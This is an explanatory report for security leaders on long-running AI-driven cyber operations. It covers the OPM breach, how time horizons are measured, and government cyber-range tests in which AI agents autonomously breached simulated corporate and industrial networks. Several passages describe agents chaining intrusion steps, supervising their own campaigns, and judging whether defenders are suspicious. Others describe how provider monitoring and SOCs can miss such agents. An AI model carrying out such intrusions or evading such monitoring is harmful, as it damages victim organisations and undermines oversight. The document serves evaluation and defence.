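# Long-horizon AI cyber operations as a concern for security leaders: the evidence and its limits

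## What a long-running AI cyber operation is

A long-running AI cyber operation is an attack on a computer network in which an AI agent carries out many linked steps towards one goal, over hours or months, with little human help. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools repeatedly, choosing each action based on the results of the last. Security specialists call a linked series of intrusion steps a campaign. AI researchers call work like this long-horizon, meaning that later steps depend on earlier ones, so the agent has to plan, remember and recover from mistakes.

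Automated hacking is older than today's AI. At the 2016 finals of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, rival programs found and patched software flaws, and exploited each other's, without human supervision. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that those programs could handle only the file formats and classes of flaw that the contest had fixed in advance. Agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read an unfamiliar error message or a document on a server and change their approach. An attacker might therefore automate a whole campaign rather than just a single task within it.

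### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 15 "tactics", each a goal that an intruder pursues at some point. Six stages are enough to follow most campaigns. The human-run breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that held the background investigations behind federal security clearances, illustrates them. The dates below come from the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), with details from the security reporter Brian Krebs's account in Krebs on Security (2016).

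| Stage | What the intruder wants | What happened at OPM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning the attack | Spring 2014: an intruder copies documents about the systems that hold background investigations |
| Initial access | A first entry into the network | 7 May 2014: an intruder logs in with a contractor's credentials |
| Persistence | A foothold that lasts | The intruder installs a back door, which survives OPM's clean-up of 27 May |
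| Credential theft | Account names and passwords, ideally powerful ones | By summer 2014 the intruder holds credentials with elevated access |
| Lateral movement | Other machines and accounts | June 2014: the intruder reaches sensitive servers and probably the mainframe; later, a data centre at the Interior Department |
| Theft or disruption | Data to steal, or systems to alter or destroy | July–August 2014: background files. December 2014: personnel records. March 2015: fingerprints |

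Real intrusions repeat these stages, and OPM had two intruders. The House Oversight Committee's report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), calls them X1 and X2. In March 2014 the government's computer emergency team told OPM that data was leaving its network, and OPM decided to watch X1 for a while to learn what the intruder was after. X2 got in during that time. On 27 May OPM removed X1 in an operation it named the "Big Bang", and believed the network was clean. OPM later said the two breaches were unrelated, and the security news site Dark Reading reported that the committee criticised it for this. The committee's report found that the breaches were "likely connected and possibly coordinated". If so, the documents X1 took served as reconnaissance for X2.

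OPM noticed X2 on 15 April 2015, after a contractor flagged traffic to a web domain registered to "Steve Rogers", the civilian name of Captain America. The dwell time, or how long an intruder is inside before being discovered, was 343 days, counting from 7 May 2014.

X2 used those months to take the data in stages. When OPM carried out its clean-up, X2 had been inside for 20 days and, as far as the committee could establish, had not yet taken the background files. It took those in July and August, the 4.2 million personnel records in December, and the fingerprints on 26 March, less than three weeks before discovery. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) lists four separate thefts, starting with the system manuals. Discovery at any point would have protected whatever X2 had not yet taken.

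The completeness of the stolen files, which covered more than 21.5 million people, also mattered. According to Krebs on Security, the CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers posing as diplomats were missing from OPM's files. Anyone holding those files could look for embassy staff who should have been in them but were not, and the CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing. That comparison needs something close to the full set, so a few thousand files would have been much less useful.

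Companies have their own equivalents of the background files, such as designs, customer records and negotiating positions, and states do target them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* recounts that in May 2014 the United States charged five members of China's army over alleged commercial espionage against five US firms and a labour union. A company's loss, like OPM's, depends heavily on how long an intruder can stay and keep working, but also on ordinary controls. The committee concluded that two-factor authentication for remote logins, which OPM adopted only in early 2015, would have cut off the intruder's continued access.

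### How an agent works through a campaign

The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) uses IBM's definition of an agentic system as one that "can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision". The Belfer Center's *The Rise of Agentic AI* (2025) adds that such systems use external tools and work with other agents. A language model alone only produces text, so it needs an agent framework (many researchers say "scaffold") to do these things. The framework is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, sub-agents and instructions.

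In a typical cycle of the loop, the framework gives the model the goal, a list of tools and its notes so far. The model writes a plan and chooses one action, such as listing the machines it can reach. The framework carries out the action and returns the output as text. The model compares that output with the expected result and records details for later use, such as which accounts work, which machines it has reached and which approaches failed. It then chooses the next action.

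The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs such an agent on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. The agent has to get data out of a protected internal database, a task that takes 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones. It has standard security-testing tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

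No model can fit a log of that size in its context window, so the framework uses context compaction, which replaces older parts of the log with a summary. The summary can leave out details the agent needs later. For example, the agent might see a password at step 4 and need it at step 27. If the summary omitted the password, the campaign may fail.

Sub-agents are another way round the limit. A lead agent can give a bounded task, such as sorting a batch of files, to a second agent with its own fresh memory and get back a short report. Several sub-agents can work in parallel, and the lead's notes stay uncluttered. But the lead depends on reports it has not checked, so if a sub-agent wrongly reports a dead end, the lead may abandon the only route that works.

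The failures that researchers recorded in early agents correspond to steps in this loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, listed irrelevant commands (bad planning), losing track of the state of the operation (bad memory) and failure to recover from simple errors (bad reading of results). Dotterrer and colleagues add that agents often stopped after reaching one objective, or fixated on a minor misconfiguration when a critical flaw was close by. Newer models have since overtaken the ones studied, but a security leader reading any later test can still ask whether the agent planned, kept track of the operation and recovered from errors.

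### Three clocks

Reports about AI and hacking quote lengths of time constantly, and the lengths measure different things.

The length of an AI cyber operation can be measured in three ways. The first is the working time a skilled professional would need for the task, which researchers use to express difficulty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses this measure for its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The second is machine running time, from the start of the agent's run to its end. The third is calendar time, from an intruder's first entry until it leaves or is removed.

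People often confuse the first two, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the AI can replace. Because the labour must be serial, METR reasons that a thousand separate one-hour problems amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times. Trying the same weakness on a thousand companies is therefore a short task repeated many times, while getting from one foothold to one company's most protected database may be a long task.

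Calendar time is only loosely related to the other two. Nobody can infer from OPM's 343 days how many hours the intruders worked. Some delays don't depend on skill, such as waiting for an administrator to log in or for a clean-up to end. Suppose a campaign requires 40 hours of skilled human work and an agent does it five times faster, in eight hours of machine time. If the agent must also wait a week for an event inside the target on three separate occasions, the campaign still takes more than three weeks. An attacker who fears detection might deliberately prolong it further.

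An AI's time horizon in tests therefore does not convert into the length of a campaign it could run, and a campaign of several months does not necessarily require an AI with a horizon of several months. If the framework stores its state well and the work divides into largely independent pieces, an agent with a far shorter horizon could keep a campaign going. How far real intrusions divide this way is an open question. METR warns against speculating about horizons of months or years, partly because its test tasks are self-contained and most months-long human work involves collaboration.

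### From advice to full control

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents one with five levels, from AI as a tool to fully autonomous AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars and gets six. A defender mostly needs to know where the attacker still needs a person, and for that three levels will do:

- **AI that advises.** It explains, suggests or writes code. A human decides on each step and carries it out.
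- **AI that acts between decision points.** A decision point is a moment when a human approves, redirects or stops what the agent does. Between those moments the agent works alone, perhaps for many steps.
- **AI that runs the whole campaign.** A human may choose the goal. After that the agent picks its own route, deals with setbacks and decides when it has finished.

The espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025 belongs at the middle level: AI did 80–90% of the work, and humans stepped in at critical decision points. But Dotterrer and colleagues call it "fully automated", in a sentence that ends "with limited human intervention". The two descriptions are easy to confuse when automation is judged only by AI's share of the work. An operation can be 95% automated by that measure and still stop if no human approves the next move.

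The level also describes an operation, and only indirectly a model. The same model can advise in one operation and act alone in another, depending on the framework and on what its user permits. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that attacking agents in the research literature mostly ran without human approval, though often in sandboxes, which are sealed environments where a mistake does no damage. An intelligence service with a valuable foothold has more to lose, and may keep a person involved even when the agent could manage alone. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* says the highest level could be feasible before 2030, but that states have so far kept the ability to pause, redirect or abort their operations.

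Human decision points also limit the attacker. Each one takes a competent person's time, so the number of campaigns a group can run at once depends on its staff. An attacker who removes them can run more campaigns but loses a chance to catch the agent's errors.

### Capability, observed use and harm

Three kinds of evidence turn up in this field, and each supports a different claim.

Capability is what an AI system can do under test. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range, in 6 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model can chain those steps on the range, but not whether anyone has used it or another model to do the same against a real company.

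Observed use is what investigators have found attackers doing. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its documented campaigns. Records of use always lag behind the attacks. A campaign that began in December 2026 and stayed hidden for as long as X2 did would be discovered in November 2027, so a lack of recorded campaigns in the past few months is weak evidence that none are under way.

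Harm is what the victim loses. People disagree about the harm from the OPM theft, even though a congressional committee spent a year investigating it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July 2015 that it remained unclear how anyone might use the data, and noted that victims cannot replace their fingerprints as they can their identity numbers. A writer at the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the government could mitigate the losses because it knew what the thieves had taken. Later reporting pointed to serious damage but did not tie it to the OPM theft alone. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* dates the first alarming identifications of undercover officers to around 2013, before the background files left OPM. It is much easier to establish that a theft succeeded than to establish what harm it caused, and an AI's involvement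 will not make the harm easier to trace.

### Two senses of automated oversight

"Automated oversight" can refer to something attackers or defenders do. For attackers, it means an agent supervising its own campaign. A lead agent checks its sub-agents' reports, notices when an approach has stalled, judges whether the defenders have become suspicious, and decides whether to continue, wait or stop. Humans otherwise make these judgements at decision points, so an operation can come closer to the highest level of autonomy if its agent is better at supervising itself.

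On the defensive side, it means software that an AI company or the victim uses to watch for such a campaign. An AI company can examine how customers use its models, a practice called provider monitoring. It may see the attacker's instructions and the agent's plans, but often little of the victim's network. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the developer sees nothing. The victim's security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to alerts, sees logins and traffic. It must infer from these what the intruder intends and whether it is a person or a machine.

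In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues expect a gap to open between how well defenders detect attacks by agents and how well they detect traditional ones. Part of the difficulty is that single steps can look harmless, as when X2 entered OPM with a contractor's valid login. As Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues, this kind of intrusion is visible in how behaviour lines up "across time, across systems, and across organizations", and no single observer sees all of that.

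## Reading measurements of how long a cyber task AI can finish

One way to track how fast AI is getting better at hacking is to measure its time horizon, which is how long a cyber task it can finish, in hours of skilled human work. Published estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. Estimates of the horizon itself vary far more, because they depend on which tasks the testers chose, which success rate they report and how much computing they allowed.

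### How researchers compute a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and found that the horizon of leading models on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Testers first collect tasks that a program can score, then time people doing them. METR hires skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks. A typical task had about four human attempts, but 29% had no usable timings, and for those METR used a value from an expert.

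METR thinks its timings of human contractors are too long, since a contractor new to a system works more slowly than someone who maintains it. This matters less for hacking, because an intruder is usually new to the system too.

Next the testers run the model on every task, six times each in METR's case, and fit a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

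Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Suppose the fit for some model gives α = 6 and β = 1. The curve then predicts 88% success on 16-minute tasks and 12% on tasks of a little over four hours. The model's 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, but its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, so two horizons can be compared directly only if they use the same success rate.

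A model succeeds about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, mostly because it consistently completes some of them and consistently fails others. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. An attacker whose agent fails at a task therefore gains less from running it again than if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

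The curve is also based on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The difficulty of cyber tasks may also rise unevenly with human time.

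### What the cyber estimates show

AISI has the best-documented series for cyber. Its "narrow" suite consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, using skills such as reverse engineering and attacking web applications. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate counts from late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering first appeared. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

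Each of these doubling times comes from a line fitted to a small number of models. To test how much the February figure depends on any one model, AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human times are a weaker point, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the others.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a separate study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours. METR had added both models to its chart by February 2026.

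Absolute time horizons transfer poorly between studies. An older study, Peters's *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), used five existing cyber benchmarks and found a doubling time of about 5 months, close to Lyptus's. But it found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. Going from six minutes to three hours by February 2026 would take five doublings in about eight months, far faster than either study estimates. Extending Lyptus's trend backwards puts mid-2025 models at a bit over an hour. Most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks and the set-up. For example, Peters acknowledges in a follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), that the models got a single attempt at each task.

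*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from late November, reached a similar result by varying how METR handles uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that made every task look twice as long would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. The published data don't allow a test of that.

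Growth looks somewhat faster on software tasks. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts it at about 3.6 months and reports that public models reached up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks. Hacking uses many of the same skills, so these figures are some evidence about cyber, but they can't replace a cyber measurement.

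There seems to be no newer public estimate of a cyber doubling time as of early December 2026. AISI's latest cyber result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), concerns a simulated network and gives no time horizon.

### Why the tests stopped working at the top

To locate a model's 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough that its success rate falls below 80%. By May 2026, AISI was running out of such tasks. Only six tasks in its suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too after AISI lifted its limit on computing. Scores like these show that the horizon is beyond the longest tasks, but any estimate of how far beyond depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

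METR had the same problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in March by a METR researcher, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update includes longer tasks to address this problem.

Limiting the tokens a model can use lowers the figures further. AISI allows each attempt 2.5 million tokens, to keep results comparable over time, and uses a simple agent framework. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even at the 100 million tokens it allows on its cyber ranges, AISI expects that more would still help. When Lyptus raised the budget from two million to ten million tokens, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The larger budget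 alone produced nearly two doublings, equivalent to between 8 and 14 months of progress at AISI's two rates.

A fixed token cap probably also understates the growth, since AISI finds that newer models benefit most from extra tokens. Attackers choose their own budgets, so the capped figure may be about right for one who tries thousands of companies and spends little on each. An attacker who badly wants a single company's designs has good reason to spend more.

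### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Another way around a saturated test is to combine many tests, including harder ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The index has no unit as intuitive as hours, so Epoch AI measured each model's distance from the trend since early 2025 in months. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

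Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to a mix-up between versions, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were also nearly saturated, so both models scored close to the maximum and looked alike, whereas newer benchmarks showed a difference between them.

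Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the rise may reflect more searching. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. A claim that a model is "months ahead in cyber" should therefore specify which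 skill it refers to.

### Why a long horizon does not show a covert campaign

All these time horizons were measured on tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check on whether the agent had reached it. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work and found that agents do worse as tasks get messier. In a real intrusion, the agent has to define the problem itself, for example by deciding which of several hundred machines to focus on, often with little evidence.

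The scoring also ignores how likely an agent is to be detected. An agent that fails forty times before succeeding gets the same credit as one that succeeds at once, although the forty failures might have set off an alarm on a company's network. AISI cautions that its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a university's live network, but it also leaves this question largely open. Participants had up to 10 hours of active work, while most professional tests last one to two weeks. The IT team knew about the test and approved flagged actions that it would normally have blocked.

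Staying hidden may also be a hard skill to train. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that this works less well where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's November update included tasks like this, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. An intruder gets similarly poor feedback on stealth, because defenders who notice something have good reason to keep quiet, as OPM did while it watched its first intruder.

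It is disputed how much to discount a benchmark time horizon for real conditions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those on the companies' real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Neither comparison involves hacking, which is in one respect easier to check than research or report-writing because a login either works or doesn't. AI's performance on single technical steps may therefore carry over to real networks fairly well, while its judgement about when to stay inactive to avoid detection, which no published time horizon measures, may carry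 over badly.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses "time horizon" differently from METR, to mean how long an attacker keeps pursuing a goal, including the preparation. A patient attacker in this sense can wait for a good moment and learn from failed attempts. A horizon of several months in a threat report probably refers to this kind of patience, not to the length of task an AI can finish.

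### What to plan on

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so small differences between estimates of d quickly compound into large differences in the projected horizon.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Lyptus, from The Decoder | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 19 times |
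| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times | about 100 times |

The starting point matters as much as the rate. Suppose a company wants to know when agents will succeed half the time at a cyber task that takes an expert a 40-hour week. Starting from Lyptus's 3.1 hours in February 2026, agents would reach that level in summer 2028 at AISI's slower rate, or summer 2027 at its faster rate. Starting from the 10.5 hours that the same model reached with more tokens, they would reach it in about May 2027 at the slower rate, or November 2026 at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends, so the later dates look the least likely.

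People who work with these numbers every day also struggle to forecast them. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest software horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March Cotra thought this "much too conservative". METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

Some decisions are the same at any of these rates. Even at the slowest, the horizon nearly triples in a year, so an annual risk assessment will rely on outdated figures for much of the year. A quarterly review limits the growth between reviews to about 30% at AISI's slower rate and 56% at its faster one. Over a three-year contract, the horizon grows at least twentyfold, so a control that works mainly by making a skilled person spend several tedious days getting past it is a poor purchase at either rate.

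Measures that already work against human attackers are useful whether or not the forecast is right. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. It advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The four dates above vary too much to support a plan that depends on a specific date. A company that delays a control until 2028 because the slow trend seems to allow it would be too late under three of the four.

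## Reading tests on simulated company networks

A time horizon is measured on separate tasks. Testers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to find out whether an agent can combine such tasks into an intrusion. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's hardest range in all 12 attempts. How much this should worry a company depends on details of the test, such as where in the network the model started and whether anyone was defending the network.

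### What a range adds to single tasks

Many cyber benchmarks use capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), even the hardest of these tasks test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks but completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in only 3 of 10 attempts.

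Scores on simulated networks can jump suddenly, partly because the risk of failure accumulates over many steps. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps and a single failure ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 19% of the time. At 98% per step it finishes 52% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Real agents can retry a failed step or look for another route, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they show how a small improvement on single steps can produce a large jump in scores. A sudden jump in scores is therefore only weak evidence of an equally sudden jump in the underlying skills, although an attacker benefits from it just the same.

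Some errors also appear only when a model has to carry out a chain of tasks, because short tasks end before the errors can accumulate. *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or fix problems they caused themselves.

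### What to ask about a result

The same score can mean very different things, depending on the answers to these questions:

- Where did the agent start? It might begin on the open internet, inside the network without an account, or with a working login. An agent that starts inside has skipped initial access.
- What counted as success? Recovering one password is a much narrower goal than finding valuable files and getting them out.
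- Did the testers plant a weakness? If so, a way through certainly existed, and it was one that the testers had thought of.
- Who was defending? Sometimes nobody is. Otherwise it may be software that blocks suspicious actions, or people who investigate and respond.
- How much could the agent spend? *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting results across a range of budgets. Large budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and small ones indicate what is within reach of attackers with little money.
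- How many attempts did the model get, and on how many different networks?
- Were the model's safeguards on? Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters around them. A test without these measures what the model can do, which may be far more than a member of the public can get from it.

A success rate measured over only a few attempts is imprecise. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If a second model succeeds in 6 of 10, its interval is about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that these results don't establish that the second model is better. Success in 12 of 12 attempts is much more informative, since it puts the true rate above about 74%.

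Even that interval applies only to further attempts on the same network. In METR's data on single tasks, a model tended to pass or fail a given task consistently, and the same may be true of networks. Twelve successes on one network could partly reflect how well that network happened to suit the model.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones has around 20 machines in four subnets. According to The Decoder, the agent starts with no credentials, so it has to steal them on its way to the protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

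In most other respects the range is easy. It has no defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a route for it to find. The test software reports to the agent whether it has finished, but not whether it is getting closer.

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, meaning versions saved at different points in the model's development. The earlier one, tested in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range, in the 3 of 10 attempts mentioned above. In May, AISI reported that the later one finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

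The average number of completed steps shows partial progress that these counts leave out. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 without ever finishing. Partial progress can still be dangerous, because an agent that stalls halfway through a real intrusion may already hold working credentials, and its user could take over from there.

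Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised the scores. A larger budget may also help more in one long attempt than in several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that splitting the budget across parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's actions have lasting effects on its environment. That comparison used software and mathematics tasks, but actions on a network also have lasting effects.

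AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The April checkpoint failed to complete the range, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

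In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had given it access. Those limits offer a company little reassurance unless it is confident that its own network is much better protected than The Last Ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next ranges to be harder. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. Its designers worked through the likely threats, and experts reviewed the design. The fullest press account, Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), adds that the US security company SpecterOps helped to build the range and that Britain's National Cyber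 Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its architecture. The work took five months.

The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and controlling who can log in to what. It has three forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. A forest is the outermost security boundary in Active Directory, so an administrator of one has no automatic rights in another. The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that detects and blocks attacks.

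Each model started on a machine that had security-testing tools and was connected to the network, but it had no credentials for the network. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest and prove this by recovering the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

| Model | Attempts solved | Median running time | Median cost |
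| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, below the token limit for The Last Ones.

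The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is the time of the fastest run, which lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Some outlets also compared the five hours with the five months spent building the network, but as Thesis9 points out, attacking a network is a different task from building one. The running times are also not time horizons.

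The models' methods may matter more to defenders than their speed, because software that recognises known techniques is less useful against an attacker that can devise new ones. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They used knowledge of cryptography and of how operating systems and network protocols work internally. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

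AISI's finding also supports OpenAI's November 2026 rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's internal risk scale. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

### What the conditions do to the Zero Energy result

AISI's technical report discusses its caveats at length, and Zorz lists most of them. Some test conditions made the task easier than a real attack, and others made it harder.

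| Condition in the test | Likely effect, compared with a real attack |
| --- | --- |
| No SOC, and no person or AI responding to incidents | Easier |
| A router misconfiguration gave unintended access to internal systems | Easier |
| Credential Guard, a Windows protection for login secrets, was off | Easier |
| Security patches dated from before September 2026 | Easier than at a company that patches promptly |
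| One narrow goal | Easier than finding and removing data |
| Small network with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear: less to search, but fewer ways in |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No human steering the agent | Harder |
| Safeguards disabled | Easier than with the public version |

The lack of a SOC is probably the most important of these. Endpoint protection ran throughout, but nobody investigated what it flagged. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time to isolate a machine or reset a password. For a company whose team works only in office hours, the fastest run matters more, because it would fit into a single night.

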